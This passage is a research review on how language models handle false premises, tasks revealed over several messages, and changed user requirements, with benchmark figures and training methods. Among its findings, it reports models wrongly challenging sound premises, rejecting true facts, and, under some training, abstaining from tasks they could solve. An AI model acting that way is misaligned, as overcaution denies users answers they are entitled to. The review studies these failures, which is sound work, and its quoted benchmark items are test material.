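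Questions about things that do not exist can be easier to detect. When Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B about invented and real countries, the same kind of confidence measure reached 0.90, compared with 0.49 for that model on CREPE. The model was apparently less confident about the unfamiliar names, a cue that is missing when a false premise concerns familiar things.

Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations did better on CREPE than the models did when asked directly, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.78. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the classifiers learned from labelled examples and the models were given none. Still, the activations contained information about the premise that the models' answers did not reflect.

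### The cost of objecting to sound questions

Telling a model to look for false premises can make it challenge more of them, but it can also make it challenge sound ones. Wagner tested Llama 3.1 8B on 120 questions with false premises and 120 with sound ones. With an ordinary prompt, the model explicitly challenged none of the false premises. When the prompt asked it to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of the false premises, but also 57% of the sound ones. For example, it wrongly said that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones, so the instruction made it challenge more premises without helping it distinguish false ones from sound ones.

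A model may be right to challenge a false premise but still give the wrong correction. An automatic comparison with CREPE's own corrections confirmed only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises, although the comparison probably rejected some correct ones that were worded differently.

Using the internal classifier to decide which questions got the special prompt helped. Llama then challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones. Whether that is good enough depends on how common false premises are. If π is their share of all questions, t the rate at which the model challenges them and f the rate at which it challenges sound questions, the share of challenges that are deserved is

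πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) estimated π by labelling 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. About 13% had a false premise. With that value and Wagner's rates, only 16% of Llama's challenges would be justified under the special prompt alone, and 31% with the classifier. Out of every 100 questions, the model would wrongly challenge about 50 with the prompt alone and about 12 with the classifier. Because the sample is small, the true share of questions with a false premise could easily be 8% or 20%. It may be higher in medicine or law, where people asking questions often know little about the subject.

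False premises are much more common in many benchmarks than in real conversations. Wang and colleagues give as examples CREPE and PhantomBench, a 2026 benchmark by Haeji Jung and Hila Gonen. A method can therefore score well on such a benchmark but make a typical conversation worse.

To test this, Wang and colleagues ran several premise-checking methods on four benchmarks, using open models and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Some methods told the model to watch for false premises. Others had it list the question's assumptions and check each one before answering. In the baseline, the model just answered the question. Gemini 3 Flash also graded the responses from 1 to 5. A response to a question with a false premise scored 5 if it clearly identified the error and 1 if it ignored or reinforced the error. A response to a sound question scored 5 if it didn't try to correct the premise and 1 if it wrongly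 corrected it.

In almost every setting, the methods that did better on false premises did worse on sound questions. Wang and colleagues then weighted the two scores by how common each kind of question is in WildChat:

overall score = 0.13 × (score on false premises) + 0.87 × (score on sound questions)

By this measure, simply answering the question was the best method. Asking the model first whether the question contained a false premise was the worst on all four benchmarks. Under these weights, a method must gain about 6.7 points on false-premise questions to make up for each point it loses on sound ones. It can gain at most 4, so losing 0.6 points on sound questions would cancel out even the largest possible gain.

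The models had trouble mainly with the checking step. Wang and colleagues gave them individual premises known to be true or false, some about cancer and some synthetic ones built from the database Wikidata. The next table shows the results in percent. The models had no supporting documents, except where the table lists web search.

| Model | Cancer: false rejected | Cancer: true accepted | Wikidata: false rejected | Wikidata: true accepted |
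|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.0 | 32.8 | 92.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 96.0 | 31.0 | 93.7 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 97.0 | 22.4 | 96.0 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.0 | 15.5 | 92.3 | 26.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 98.0 | 23.3 | 98.0 | 9.0 |

The high rejection rates for false premises mostly reflect a tendency to reject premises whether or not they are true. Gemma rejected 98% of the false Wikidata premises, but also 91% of the true ones. Even Gemini rejected about two-thirds of the true premises about cancer, and web search did not help. Turning on reasoning lowered Gemini's acceptance of these true premises from 32.8% to 21.6% when it had no documents. On BullshitBench, reasoning often had the opposite effect and made models accept more nonsense. One possible explanation is that reasoning strengthens whatever behavior the prompt encourages, which is answering the question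 on BullshitBench and finding a fault in the premise tests.

The study is good evidence against asking a weak fact-checker to examine every question, but weaker evidence that answering directly serves users best. The grade for sound questions measures only whether the model wrongly corrected the user, so a fluent but wrong answer can get 5 out of 5. The weighted score also penalizes a needless correction as much as an unchallenged falsehood. In a question about cancer treatment, the unchallenged falsehood could do much more harm, so a few needless corrections may be acceptable if they help prevent it.

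### A false description that the user keeps repeating

In the studies described so far, each question was independent of the others. Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *FPCO-Dialog*, tested what happens when a user repeats the same false premise over several turns. They gave 20 models 1,080 images and asked ten questions about each. The first three questions described an object in the image correctly. From the fourth question on, the description contained an error about the object's identity (calling a train a bus, for example), a visible attribute such as its colour, or its location.

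Two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each response corrected the description. They saw the correct and incorrect wording but not the image. Their verdicts agreed well with those of two human annotators on 360 responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 to 0.86. The main measure is the average correction rate up to a given question. If cₜ is the share of responses to question t that correct the error, the measure at question K is

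(c₄ + c₅ + … + c_K) / (K − 3)

A response can correct a false premise and still answer the question. When a user called a pickup truck a sedan and asked which way it was facing, Qwen3.6-Plus mentioned the mistake and then answered that the truck was facing left. This is often possible with ordinary false premises, but many BullshitBench questions have no useful answer.

The models corrected about 37% of the false descriptions overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected 65%, GPT-4.1 59%, GPT-4o 48%, GPT-5.4 29% and GPT-5 about 8%. On BullshitBench, by contrast, GPT-5.4 rejected 48% of the questions and GPT-4o 12%, so a model can evidently get better at rejecting meaningless questions while getting worse at correcting a user's slips. The models corrected the accurate descriptions in the first three questions only about 1% of the time. The test doesn't return to accurate descriptions later, so it can't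 show whether models start wrongly correcting them after seeing several errors.

Models corrected 56% of the identity errors, 41% of the attribute errors and 15% of the location errors. Some of the location errors hardly mattered to the question, as when the user described a pizza as being near an oven and asked about the colour of its crust. Ma and colleagues don't treat every uncorrected error as a failure, because the model may have interpreted the question as the user meant it and answered it. Small changes of wording also affect the results. In a follow-up test on 30 images with alternative errors, location errors were still corrected least often, but the order of the other two types was unstable.

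For half of the models, the correction rate fell by more than five percentage points between the fourth and tenth questions of the dialogue, and the largest fall was 15.9 points. The running average partly hides such changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, corrected about 70% of the errors when they first appeared and 64% on average over the next six questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, corrected slightly more errors later on than at first.

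A fall could mean that a model had begun to accept the wrong description because its earlier replies had gone along with it, or that the model did not repeat a correction it had already made. The questions were fixed in advance, so the user went on calling the train a bus even after a correction. The overall rates don't distinguish between these explanations. Telling them apart would require comparing dialogues in which the model corrected the first error with those in which it didn't.

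## A task given in pieces over several messages

People often begin with a rough request and add the details later. A model that guessed a missing detail can replace the guess once the user supplies the real one. To test whether models do this, Laban and Hayashi split complete tasks into pieces.

### A snowball problem in five messages

One of the tasks comes from GSM8K, the set of school-level maths problems. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he will take to have 60. Eight melt per hour, so his supply grows by 12 an hour and he needs 5 hours. The split version has five pieces:

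| Piece | New information | What the model can work out so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user wants to know when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight | Nothing |
| 2 | The fight is with his sister | Nothing |
| 3 | He makes 20 snowballs an hour | His speed, but not how many he needs |
| 4 | He wants 60 | 3 hours, if none melt |
| 5 | Two melt every 15 minutes | 5 hours |

The simulated user always opens with the first piece. It then picks the piece that best fits the model's last reply, so a model that asks how fast Jay works should get that piece next. A model that asks several questions at once still gets only one piece. The model gets no warning that more details will follow.

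A model that answers the first message has to invent how many snowballs Jay needs and how fast he makes them, and it will probably also assume that none melt. It might answer half an hour, for 30 snowballs at one a minute. The later messages contradict all of this, but the model has to notice and redo the calculation. Patching an old answer can fail even when all the facts are available. If the model has reached 3 hours by the fourth message and a later one mentions the melting, it might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours and add 1.2 hours to replace them, for a total of 4.2 hours. This is wrong because snowballs keep melting while Jay makes the replacements.

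Splitting an instruction also changes its wording, which could make the task harder. Laban and Hayashi therefore ran each task three ways: with the original instruction, with all the pieces listed in one message, and with one piece per message. With the list, the models kept 95.1% of their performance on the original instruction, so the change in wording explains little of any drop when the pieces arrive in separate messages. The figure is high partly because the researchers had already dropped instructions whose list version scored below 80% of the original's score in trial runs. This doesn't weaken the comparison between the list and the separate messages, since both use the same pieces.

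The scoring favours the separate messages. A model can attempt an answer after each message, and Laban and Hayashi count its best attempt, so a lucky early guess counts as a success. When everything arrives at once, the model has only one attempt.

### Average, aptitude and unreliability

A model's replies vary from run to run, so Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times and scored each run from 0 to 100. They calculated three measures for each instruction:

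- average = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₁₀) / 10, where each S is the score of one run
- aptitude = the 90th percentile of the scores, an estimate of how well the model does in a good run
- unreliability = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile, the gap between a good run and a bad one

These invented scores show how the measures can differ:

| | Ten scores, sorted | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
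| One message | 85, 85, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 95, 95 | 90 | 95 | 10 |
| Several messages | 20, 20, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 80, 90, 90 | 60 | 90 | 70 |

The average falls by a third, although the model's good runs are almost as good as before. Its bad runs are much worse.

The distinction is coarser for four of the study's six tasks, because each run either passes (100) or fails (0). A model that solves a problem in six of ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100 on that problem. If it solved the problem every time when it had the full instruction, the whole loss counts as lost reliability. High aptitude on these tasks may therefore mean only that the model sometimes succeeds.

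### Results for 15 models

Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models on 600 instructions, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best available in early 2025. These are GPT-4.1's average scores on the six tasks:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
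| Writing a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Writing a database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Choosing commands for other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Solving a maths problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Describing a table in a sentence | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarising documents with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Every model did worse on every task when the pieces came separately. Scores fell by an average of 39% compared with the original instruction. This averages relative drops, so the fall from 26.5 to 13.3 in summarising counts for more than the fall from 96.6 to 72.6 in programming. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 38% on this measure and by 27 points on average.

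Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. With a complete instruction, the better models were also more reliable, but this advantage almost disappeared when the instruction came in pieces. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unreliability rose from 13 to about 50 points, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 49 to 56. Reasoning didn't help either, as the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost 36% and 39% of their performance.

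The number of messages alone doesn't explain the drop. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a ten-sentence document from German to English about as well when they received two sentences per message as when they received it all at once. In that task, new sentences leave the earlier translation intact. Laban and Hayashi suggest that models get lost mainly in tasks where each new detail can force a revision of everything so far, as learning that snowballs melt does.

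The drop was already present with two pieces. The researchers took 31 instructions and split each one into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with the complete instruction and 49 with two pieces. The researchers conclude that the number of pieces makes little difference and that only giving everything at once restores reliability. But GPT-4o's unreliability kept rising, to 71 with eight pieces, which fits that conclusion only loosely. A simpler task might suffer less from being split in two, because the researchers chose only instructions long enough to make eight pieces, whereas most in the main experiment had three to five.

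### Four possible causes

Laban and Hayashi searched the conversations for behaviour that went along with failure, and they propose four causes.

One problem is that models answer too early. In the maths and programming tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. All 15 models did better when they waited. However, the comparison mixes different problems, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

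Models also seem to build on their earlier answers instead of replacing them. Their answers grew with each attempt, and the final ones were typically 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction. Even working programs were 27% longer, as one would expect if models keep adding to programs they wrote for different requirements.

The evidence that models neglect the middle of a conversation comes from the summarising task, in which the user supplied new documents with each message. In summaries written after the eighth message, 20% of the citations were to documents from that message, and 8% were to documents from the second or third. The effect was weaker in the better models.

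The last proposed cause is long replies, in which a model may make more assumptions and later mistake them for the user's requirements. The researchers ranked each model's ten runs on each instruction by reply length. In programming, the runs with the shortest replies scored 55.3 on average and those with the longest 42.5, and four other tasks showed the same pattern. Because the ranking compares runs of the same model on the same instruction, the instruction's difficulty can't explain the difference. But the mistakes may cause the long replies, since a model that has gone wrong may write more as it tries to fix its answer.

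All of this evidence is correlational, and experiments that remove or edit the model's earlier replies test the causes more directly. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that models get lost because of a gap between what the user intends and what the model understands, not because they are unreliable. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than the paper suggests, because unreliability describes how much the results vary, not why. A model that mistakes an unfinished request for a finished one would guess differently in different runs, which would make its results vary widely.

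### Restating the requirements and reducing randomness

If models lose track of details scattered across messages, repeating those details might help. Laban and Hayashi tried this with two models on four of the tasks:

| What the model receives | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
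| One new piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a final message with all of them | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating the earlier pieces each time recovered 31% of GPT-4o-mini's loss and 18% of GPT-4o's. The final list helped more, but it also indicated that the model's earlier answers were wrong, and in a real product it's impossible to know which message will be the user's last.

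GPT-4o scored 90.9 when the list was the first message it received and 76.6 when the list came at the end. The list at the end gave it the same information, plus the warning about its earlier answers, so forgetting what the user said can't be the whole explanation. The conversation before the list seems to have lowered its score.

Warning the model in advance that the user would probably reveal the task gradually raised performance by only about 1%.

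Another possible remedy is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At the lowest setting, 0, it should nearly always pick the most likely token. With complete instructions, this reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. With one piece per message, GPT-4o's unreliability fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, and GPT-4o-mini's did not fall at all. Even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0, both models had an unreliability of about 30. Models don't always give identical output at this setting, and one different word in an early reply can change everything after it.

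Laban and Hayashi advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to gather everything they have told it, and then to paste the result into a new conversation. This gives the model a complete request without its earlier answers, although a careless summary could carry over a wrong assumption.

### Newer models

The 15 models are now well behind the best. The committee that gave the study an award at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, discussed its use of dated models but considered the conclusions still relevant to the best ones (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*).

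Laban's team later repeated the six tasks with models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, which cites a post on X, reports that by early 2026 the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Models improved most on Python tasks, where some lost only 10% to 20%.

The overall improvement may be smaller than those figures suggest. The Decoder describes the new test as comparing pieces sent in separate messages with all the pieces sent in one message, whereas the first study's 39% drop is relative to the original instruction. The first study's drop would have been about 36% if measured against all the pieces in one message.

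Two other studies also found that the problem persisted. *TurnWise* (2026) compared each model's performance in conversations with its performance on single messages, and GPT-5 Chat did worse in conversations. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reported losses of at least 31% for small models that had no special training.

### Simulated and real users

Laban and Hayashi call their experiment a "controlled underspecification stress test". They expect larger losses in real conversations, because their simulated user always supplies everything the task needs and never gives up in frustration. Laban also expects larger losses when users change their minds, which the simulated user never does.

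Losses in real use could also be smaller. Few people would open with a question as uninformative as the one about Jay, and someone who receives three clarifying questions can answer them all at once. In an earlier study that Laban and Hayashi cite, people had to pass on complete instructions through a chat interface and included every detail only 34% of the time. People evidently often leave something out, but that doesn't mean they reveal a task one fact at a time. The test with two pieces is closer to ordinary use, and GPT-4o's reliability was already much worse there.

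### The same test with document search

Many assistants search a collection of documents before each reply and add the passages they find to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, repeated the experiment with seven search methods and without any search. They simulated 1.5 million conversations across ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna.

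Their 750 questions require combining several facts. For example, a user might ask about a show and mention in a later message that its creator also voices Glenn Quagmire. The system then has to identify that person before it can find the show. Unlike Laban and Hayashi, they presented the pieces in a logical order, so later messages could refer to "that person" or "that film".

They scored answers by F1, which measures how well the words of the answer match those of the correct one:

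F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the correct answer, and R is the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer. Each conversation received the score of its best attempt, as in the original experiment.

When the question came in pieces, the average F1 without search fell 17%, from 0.230 to 0.190. With search, it fell 11.7% if the search query included everything the user had written so far, and 16.3% if it included only the latest message. Unreliability rose by 47%.

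These losses are much smaller than 39%, probably partly because the answers are short, often just a name or a date, so a wrong early answer leaves less incorrect text in the conversation than a wrong program does. The logical order of the pieces may also have helped, and the models were different. The study is therefore better evidence that the effect exists than that it is as large as originally reported.

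A system that searches for documents can also fail by searching for a vague or reworded clue and getting the wrong ones, which Handa and Azad call being "lost in translation". Or it may find the right documents over the course of the conversation, but the model fails to combine them. A better search method doesn't necessarily prevent either problem. HippoRAG2, which links facts from different documents in a graph, had the best average score on complete questions, 50.6 out of 100, but it also lost the most points when the questions were given in pieces, 6.8 or 9.9 depending on what it searched for.

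Repeating the earlier clues recovered nearly all of the loss for some of the search methods, but had recovered less than a third of it in Laban and Hayashi's test. Part of the loss with those search methods apparently came from poor searches, which are easier to correct than a model's reliance on its own earlier answers.

### Patients' follow-up questions

In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) used questions from real people instead of simulated users. They collected 2,437 conversations from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified medical professionals answer patients' questions. Each conversation has at least two follow-up questions from the same patient, and a professional answered every one.

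The researchers tested five models on 238 of these conversations, with 948 questions in total. Each model received the patient's messages in order, along with its own earlier replies. GPT-4o compared each reply with the physician's. A reply got 1 point if it matched the physician's explanation, advice, safety warnings and level of urgency, and half a point if it had one significant shortcoming, such as a missing warning. It got no points if it contained a potentially harmful error or failed to address the question.

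GPT-5 did best, but only 41.2% of its replies were fully correct. Its average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 72.3 to 47.3. Across the five models, the share of wrong answers roughly tripled between the first question and the third. After a wrong answer, another wrong answer was 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely, depending on the model.

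The decline has several possible explanations. A wrong reply may mislead the model later in the conversation. Some medical cases are also harder than others, which would likewise make wrong answers cluster in the same conversations. The follow-up questions may be harder than the opening ones, and patients wrote them in reply to a physician, not the model. If the physician suggested an ultrasound and the patient asks whether it can wait, a model that never mentioned an ultrasound is at a disadvantage. Munnangi and Savage included a version with the physicians' replies in the history in place of the model's, to separate the effect of the model's own replies from the difficulty of the questions.

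The study also has no version in which the patient gives all the information in one message. It shows that answers to real follow-up questions can be much worse than answers to opening questions, but without that comparison it can't show how much of the decline comes from receiving information gradually.

### Rewarding a model for waiting

If answering too early causes much of the loss, training a model to wait should reduce it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, tried this with reinforcement learning on maths and programming tasks. During training, the model goes through a whole conversation with its own earlier replies in the history, and its last reply earns a reward:

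- If the user has supplied every piece, the model gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.
- If the conversation stops before the user has supplied every piece, the model gets 1 for writing "Abstain" and 0 for anything else.

The model gets no advance notice of when a conversation will stop, so it has to decide from the messages whether it has enough information. Suppose it assigns probability p to the task being complete, and it solves complete tasks with probability q. Answering scores pq on average and abstaining scores 1 − p, so answering is better when p > 1/(1 + q). A model that solves 90% of complete tasks should answer once p reaches about 53%.

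At first, the model rarely reaches a correct answer in long conversations, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from. Li and colleagues therefore begin with complete tasks in one message and record the model's average reward. They then split tasks into two pieces, and add another piece each time the model reaches 80% of that initial reward, up to five. After that, the number of pieces varies at random.

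The next table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, in percent of tasks solved:

| Task | One message, before | One message, after | Separate messages, before | Separate messages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 88.4 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 82.2 |
| Programming | 60.0 | 63.2 | 35.0 | 44.8 |
| Database queries | 76.0 | 77.6 | 46.1 | 63.2 |
| Software commands | 99.0 | 97.4 | 48.5 | 52.3 |

When the pieces came separately, the model kept on average 62.6% of its single-message performance before training and 75.1% afterwards. In unfinished conversations, the rate at which it recognised that it couldn't yet solve the task rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. The improvement in database queries is encouraging because the training didn't include that kind of task. With software commands, however, the model still lost nearly half of its performance, so waiting solves only part of the problem.

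The proportion of unfinished conversations in the training matters a great deal, as tests with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B show:

| Unfinished conversations in training | Single-message performance kept | Abstained when information was missing |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

The model learned to abstain less when its training included no unfinished conversations, much as models did in the earlier experiments that rewarded only correct answers. With too many, it gave up on tasks it could have solved. Li and colleagues say this happened because abstaining is easier to learn than solving the task.

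The rewards also favour abstaining when enough conversations are unfinished. Let m be the share of unfinished conversations and q the share of finished ones that the model answers correctly. A model that couldn't tell the two apart would earn m by always abstaining and (1 − m)q by always answering, so abstaining would be better once m > q/(1 + q). Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 44% of the maths problems given in pieces, which puts the threshold at about 31%. The sharp decline in the table comes at around that level.

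The training rewards only the word "Abstain", so it doesn't teach the model to ask for the missing detail.

*Found in Conversation* reports larger gains from self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output. On maths problems, the training closed 75% to 100% of the performance gap between problems given in one message and problems given over several. After training, the models solved 92% to 100% as many problems given in pieces as they had solved from a single message before training. However, the smallest model got worse at single-message tasks.

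## A user who changes or withdraws a requirement

In the experiments with split tasks, every new message added something to the request. Real users also take things back, so a conversation can contain requirements they have replaced or proposals they have dropped. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can track which statements still apply. Its benchmark, Intent-Eval, adapts 414 of the split tasks from Laban and Hayashi's experiment, divided about equally among maths, programming, database queries and software commands.

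### Four bags of onions or two

In one maths task, the user first asks how much a chef spent on onions and then says that the chef bought four bags. Later messages add that each bag weighs 50 pounds and that a pound costs $1.50, so the answer is 4 × 50 × $1.50 = $300. The researchers made four versions of the conversation by inserting different messages after the number of bags:

| Version | Inserted user messages | Bags | Answer |
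|---|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted | None | 4 | $300 |
| Clarification | Two questions about how the number of bags matters | 4 | $300 |
| Rejected change | A proposal of two bags, then "Ignore that revision." | 4 | $300 |
| Accepted change | The same proposal, then "Let it change as proposed." | 2 | $150 |

The model replies to every message, but only its last reply counts.

Each task also has versions in a single message. One states the original task and another states the changed task directly, which shows whether the change itself makes the task harder. Two more state the original task and then add the proposal and the user's decision. These are the average scores of eight models:

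| What the user says | One message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 91.73% | 55.43% |
| Original task with clarification | not tested | 51.00% |
| Changed task, stated directly | 90.85% | not tested |
| Change proposed and accepted | 85.11% | 49.88% |
| Change proposed and rejected | 84.21% | 47.37% |

Splitting the task lowered performance by 36.30 percentage points. Compared with the uninterrupted conversation, clarification lowered it by another 4.43 points, an accepted change by 5.55 and a rejected change by 8.06. The clarification version is a fairer baseline for the two kinds of change because it also adds two messages. Compared with that version, an accepted change lowered performance by only 1.12 points and a rejected change by 3.63.

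The effect varied widely between models. A rejected proposal lowered the score of DeepSeek V4 Flash by about 2 points and that of Claude Sonnet 5 by 3, but that of the small Qwen3-8B by 19. It also varied by task. Compared with clarification, rejection lowered scores by about 9 points in maths and 7 in database queries, but by less than 1 in software commands. In programming, models did slightly better after rejection.

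The loss from clarification also varies by model and task. More than half of it comes from the programming scores of three models, including Sonnet 5, whose score fell from 88% to 58%. In database queries, clarification made no difference on average.

### Treating a dropped proposal as a requirement

Chen and colleagues suggest that models treat whatever the user has mentioned as still in force. In one maths problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user proposed $0.90 for Jairus, then rejected the idea. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered that Jairus earns $8 more than Jenny, instead of the correct $6. Models also make the opposite mistake, as when Sonnet 5 kept a car payment at 20% of a paycheck after the user had agreed to change it to 21%.

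The researchers measured how common this is in tasks that a model had solved in the uninterrupted conversation but failed after a proposed change. They used software to search each final reply for the value that no longer applied. Across ten models, the rejected value appeared in 446 of 748 new errors (59.63%) when the change was rejected, and the old value appeared in 201 of 649 (30.97%) when it was accepted.

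These percentages are weak evidence about what caused the errors. A reply might mention the rejected value only to say that it doesn't apply, then fail for another reason, and the paper doesn't report how often correct replies mention it. Many of the new errors are probably due to chance. The accuracy figures imply that about 345 conversations went from wrong to right when the researchers inserted a rejected proposal. The proposal is unlikely to have helped in most of those cases, so they roughly show how much results vary between runs.

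The versions in a single message are better evidence. Adding a proposal and its rejection lowered the score by 7.52 points even though the model had no earlier replies to rely on and little text to remember. However, some of the proposals are odd. For example, "the chef bought 2 bags of onions. Does this alternative make sense?" is a strange question because the number of bags the chef bought is a fact about the past. Models might do better with a change that a user could make, such as ordering fewer bags.

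On 372 tasks, four open models had an average score of 47.58% without interruption, 32.19% after one rejected proposal and 26.81% after four different rejected proposals. Four rounds of clarification lowered the average only to 39.45%.

### Does scoring only the last reply explain the low scores?

Some results from the uninterrupted conversations are suspicious. On database queries, seven of the eight models scored between 36% and 43%, although most of them solved over 90% of the same tasks in one message. On software commands, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored highest at 55.77%, compared with 50.96% for Sonnet 5 and 41.35% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Confusion about changed requirements can't explain these scores, because no requirements changed in these conversations.

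For software commands, the scoring is probably part of the explanation. One task asks for the total area of three triangular gardens, and the correct answer is three calls to a function that calculates a triangle's area. Suppose the user describes one garden per message and the model makes one call each time. In a working product, all three calculations would be done, but the model fails because its last reply contains only the third call. A model that repeats the earlier calls in its last reply passes, although in practice this would be wasteful, or harmful if the command were a payment.

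Several results fit this explanation. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the earlier replies in such conversations with "Acknowledged", and scores for software commands rose by 22 points, with all five models improving. Without earlier calls in the history, a model should be more likely to write out the full set. After ordinary fine-tuning on complete answers, the open model Gemma 4 26B rose from 40% to 85% on uninterrupted command tasks. Software commands were also the only one of the six tasks Laban and Hayashi studied in which the shortest replies scored worst. Chen and colleagues don't report how many replies failed only because they left out earlier calls, so the size of the effect is unknown.

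Crediting earlier replies would not solve the problem. Laban and Hayashi accepted a correct answer from any reply, yet Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.5 on software commands, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (36.3) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (33.3). Their scoring also required one reply to contain every command. A fairer method would collect the commands from the whole conversation and remove any the user cancelled or replaced.

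The last-reply rule explains much less of the database result. Models still scored 22 to 51 on these tasks under Laban and Hayashi's more generous rule. Replacing the earlier replies with "Acknowledged" raised the database score by 4 points, which could be chance. Lost information is also a poor explanation, since 98.6% of the simulated user's messages conveyed the intended details in a manual check.

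How the researchers split the tasks may matter more. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, also revealed database requests gradually, but their user says at the start what the query should return and later adds only filters. GPT-5.5 fell from 80% to 76%. In the older split tasks, the user may mention the required columns late, so a query that keeps an extra column from an earlier draft can fail even if it selects the right rows. The databases and the number of messages also differ between the studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

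Maths has a smaller scoring problem. Intent-Eval's software takes the last number in the reply as the answer, so it could score "The chef spent $300 on 4 bags" as 4. *MT-OSC* (2026) found that a similar rule wrongly rejected correct answers to split maths problems when the number was not at the end of the reply. This would exaggerate the loss from splitting only if replies in conversations end with a different number more often than replies to single messages.

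Outside these tasks, scoring only the last reply can be reasonable. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, compared this with giving credit for anything the model did in any reply. Under the looser rule, an additional 13.5% of the criteria counted as met, but agreement with clinicians (kappa) fell from 0.810 to 0.612. However, the clinicians had been told to grade the last reply, so their agreement doesn't show that scoring only the last reply is right. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, records the answer in every reply, which separates models that never find the answer from those that find it and then lose it.

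### Better results in programming

Recent models handle programming tasks split over several messages much better than older ones. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 96% of tasks given in one message and 93% of those split over several, and DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 98% and 95%. GPT-4.1 had lost 24 points in Laban and Hayashi's experiment. Both newer models also solved at least 85% in all three versions with inserted messages. Chen and colleagues think developers' work on programming assistants may have made the models more robust in conversation.

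The programming tasks are also easier for the models in two ways. A model usually writes out the whole program again when it revises it, so its last reply is complete, and the proposed change affects only the name of a function, not how the program works. Some models still had trouble. One recent model solved 99% of the tasks without interruption but only 44% after the user accepted a new name.

### Training on the requirements that still hold

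Since models do well when they get the whole task in one message, Chen and colleagues used that ability to train them for conversations. Their method, Intent-OPSD, is a form of self-distillation, like the training in *Found in Conversation*. It starts with two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher, which doesn't change, reads a single message containing only the requirements that still hold, while the student reads the whole conversation. For example, the teacher reads a task with four bags if the user rejected the proposal of two, or a task with two bags if the user accepted it.

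The student writes the final answer. At each token, the software compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to every possible next token, using what the student has written so far. The measure of disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log [P(x) / M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log [Q(x) / M(x)]

P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, M is their average, and the sums run over all tokens x. The divergence is zero when the two copies assign the same probabilities. If the student is about to write "2" where the teacher would most likely write "4", the divergence is large, and training adjusts the student to reduce it. After training, the student uses only the conversation.

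The researchers trained four open models and compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the student learns to reproduce the teacher's correct answers. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| Version | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted | 46.10 | 55.57 | 59.42 |
| Clarification | 42.71 | 51.83 | 55.55 |
| Accepted change | 40.96 | 43.03 | 50.93 |
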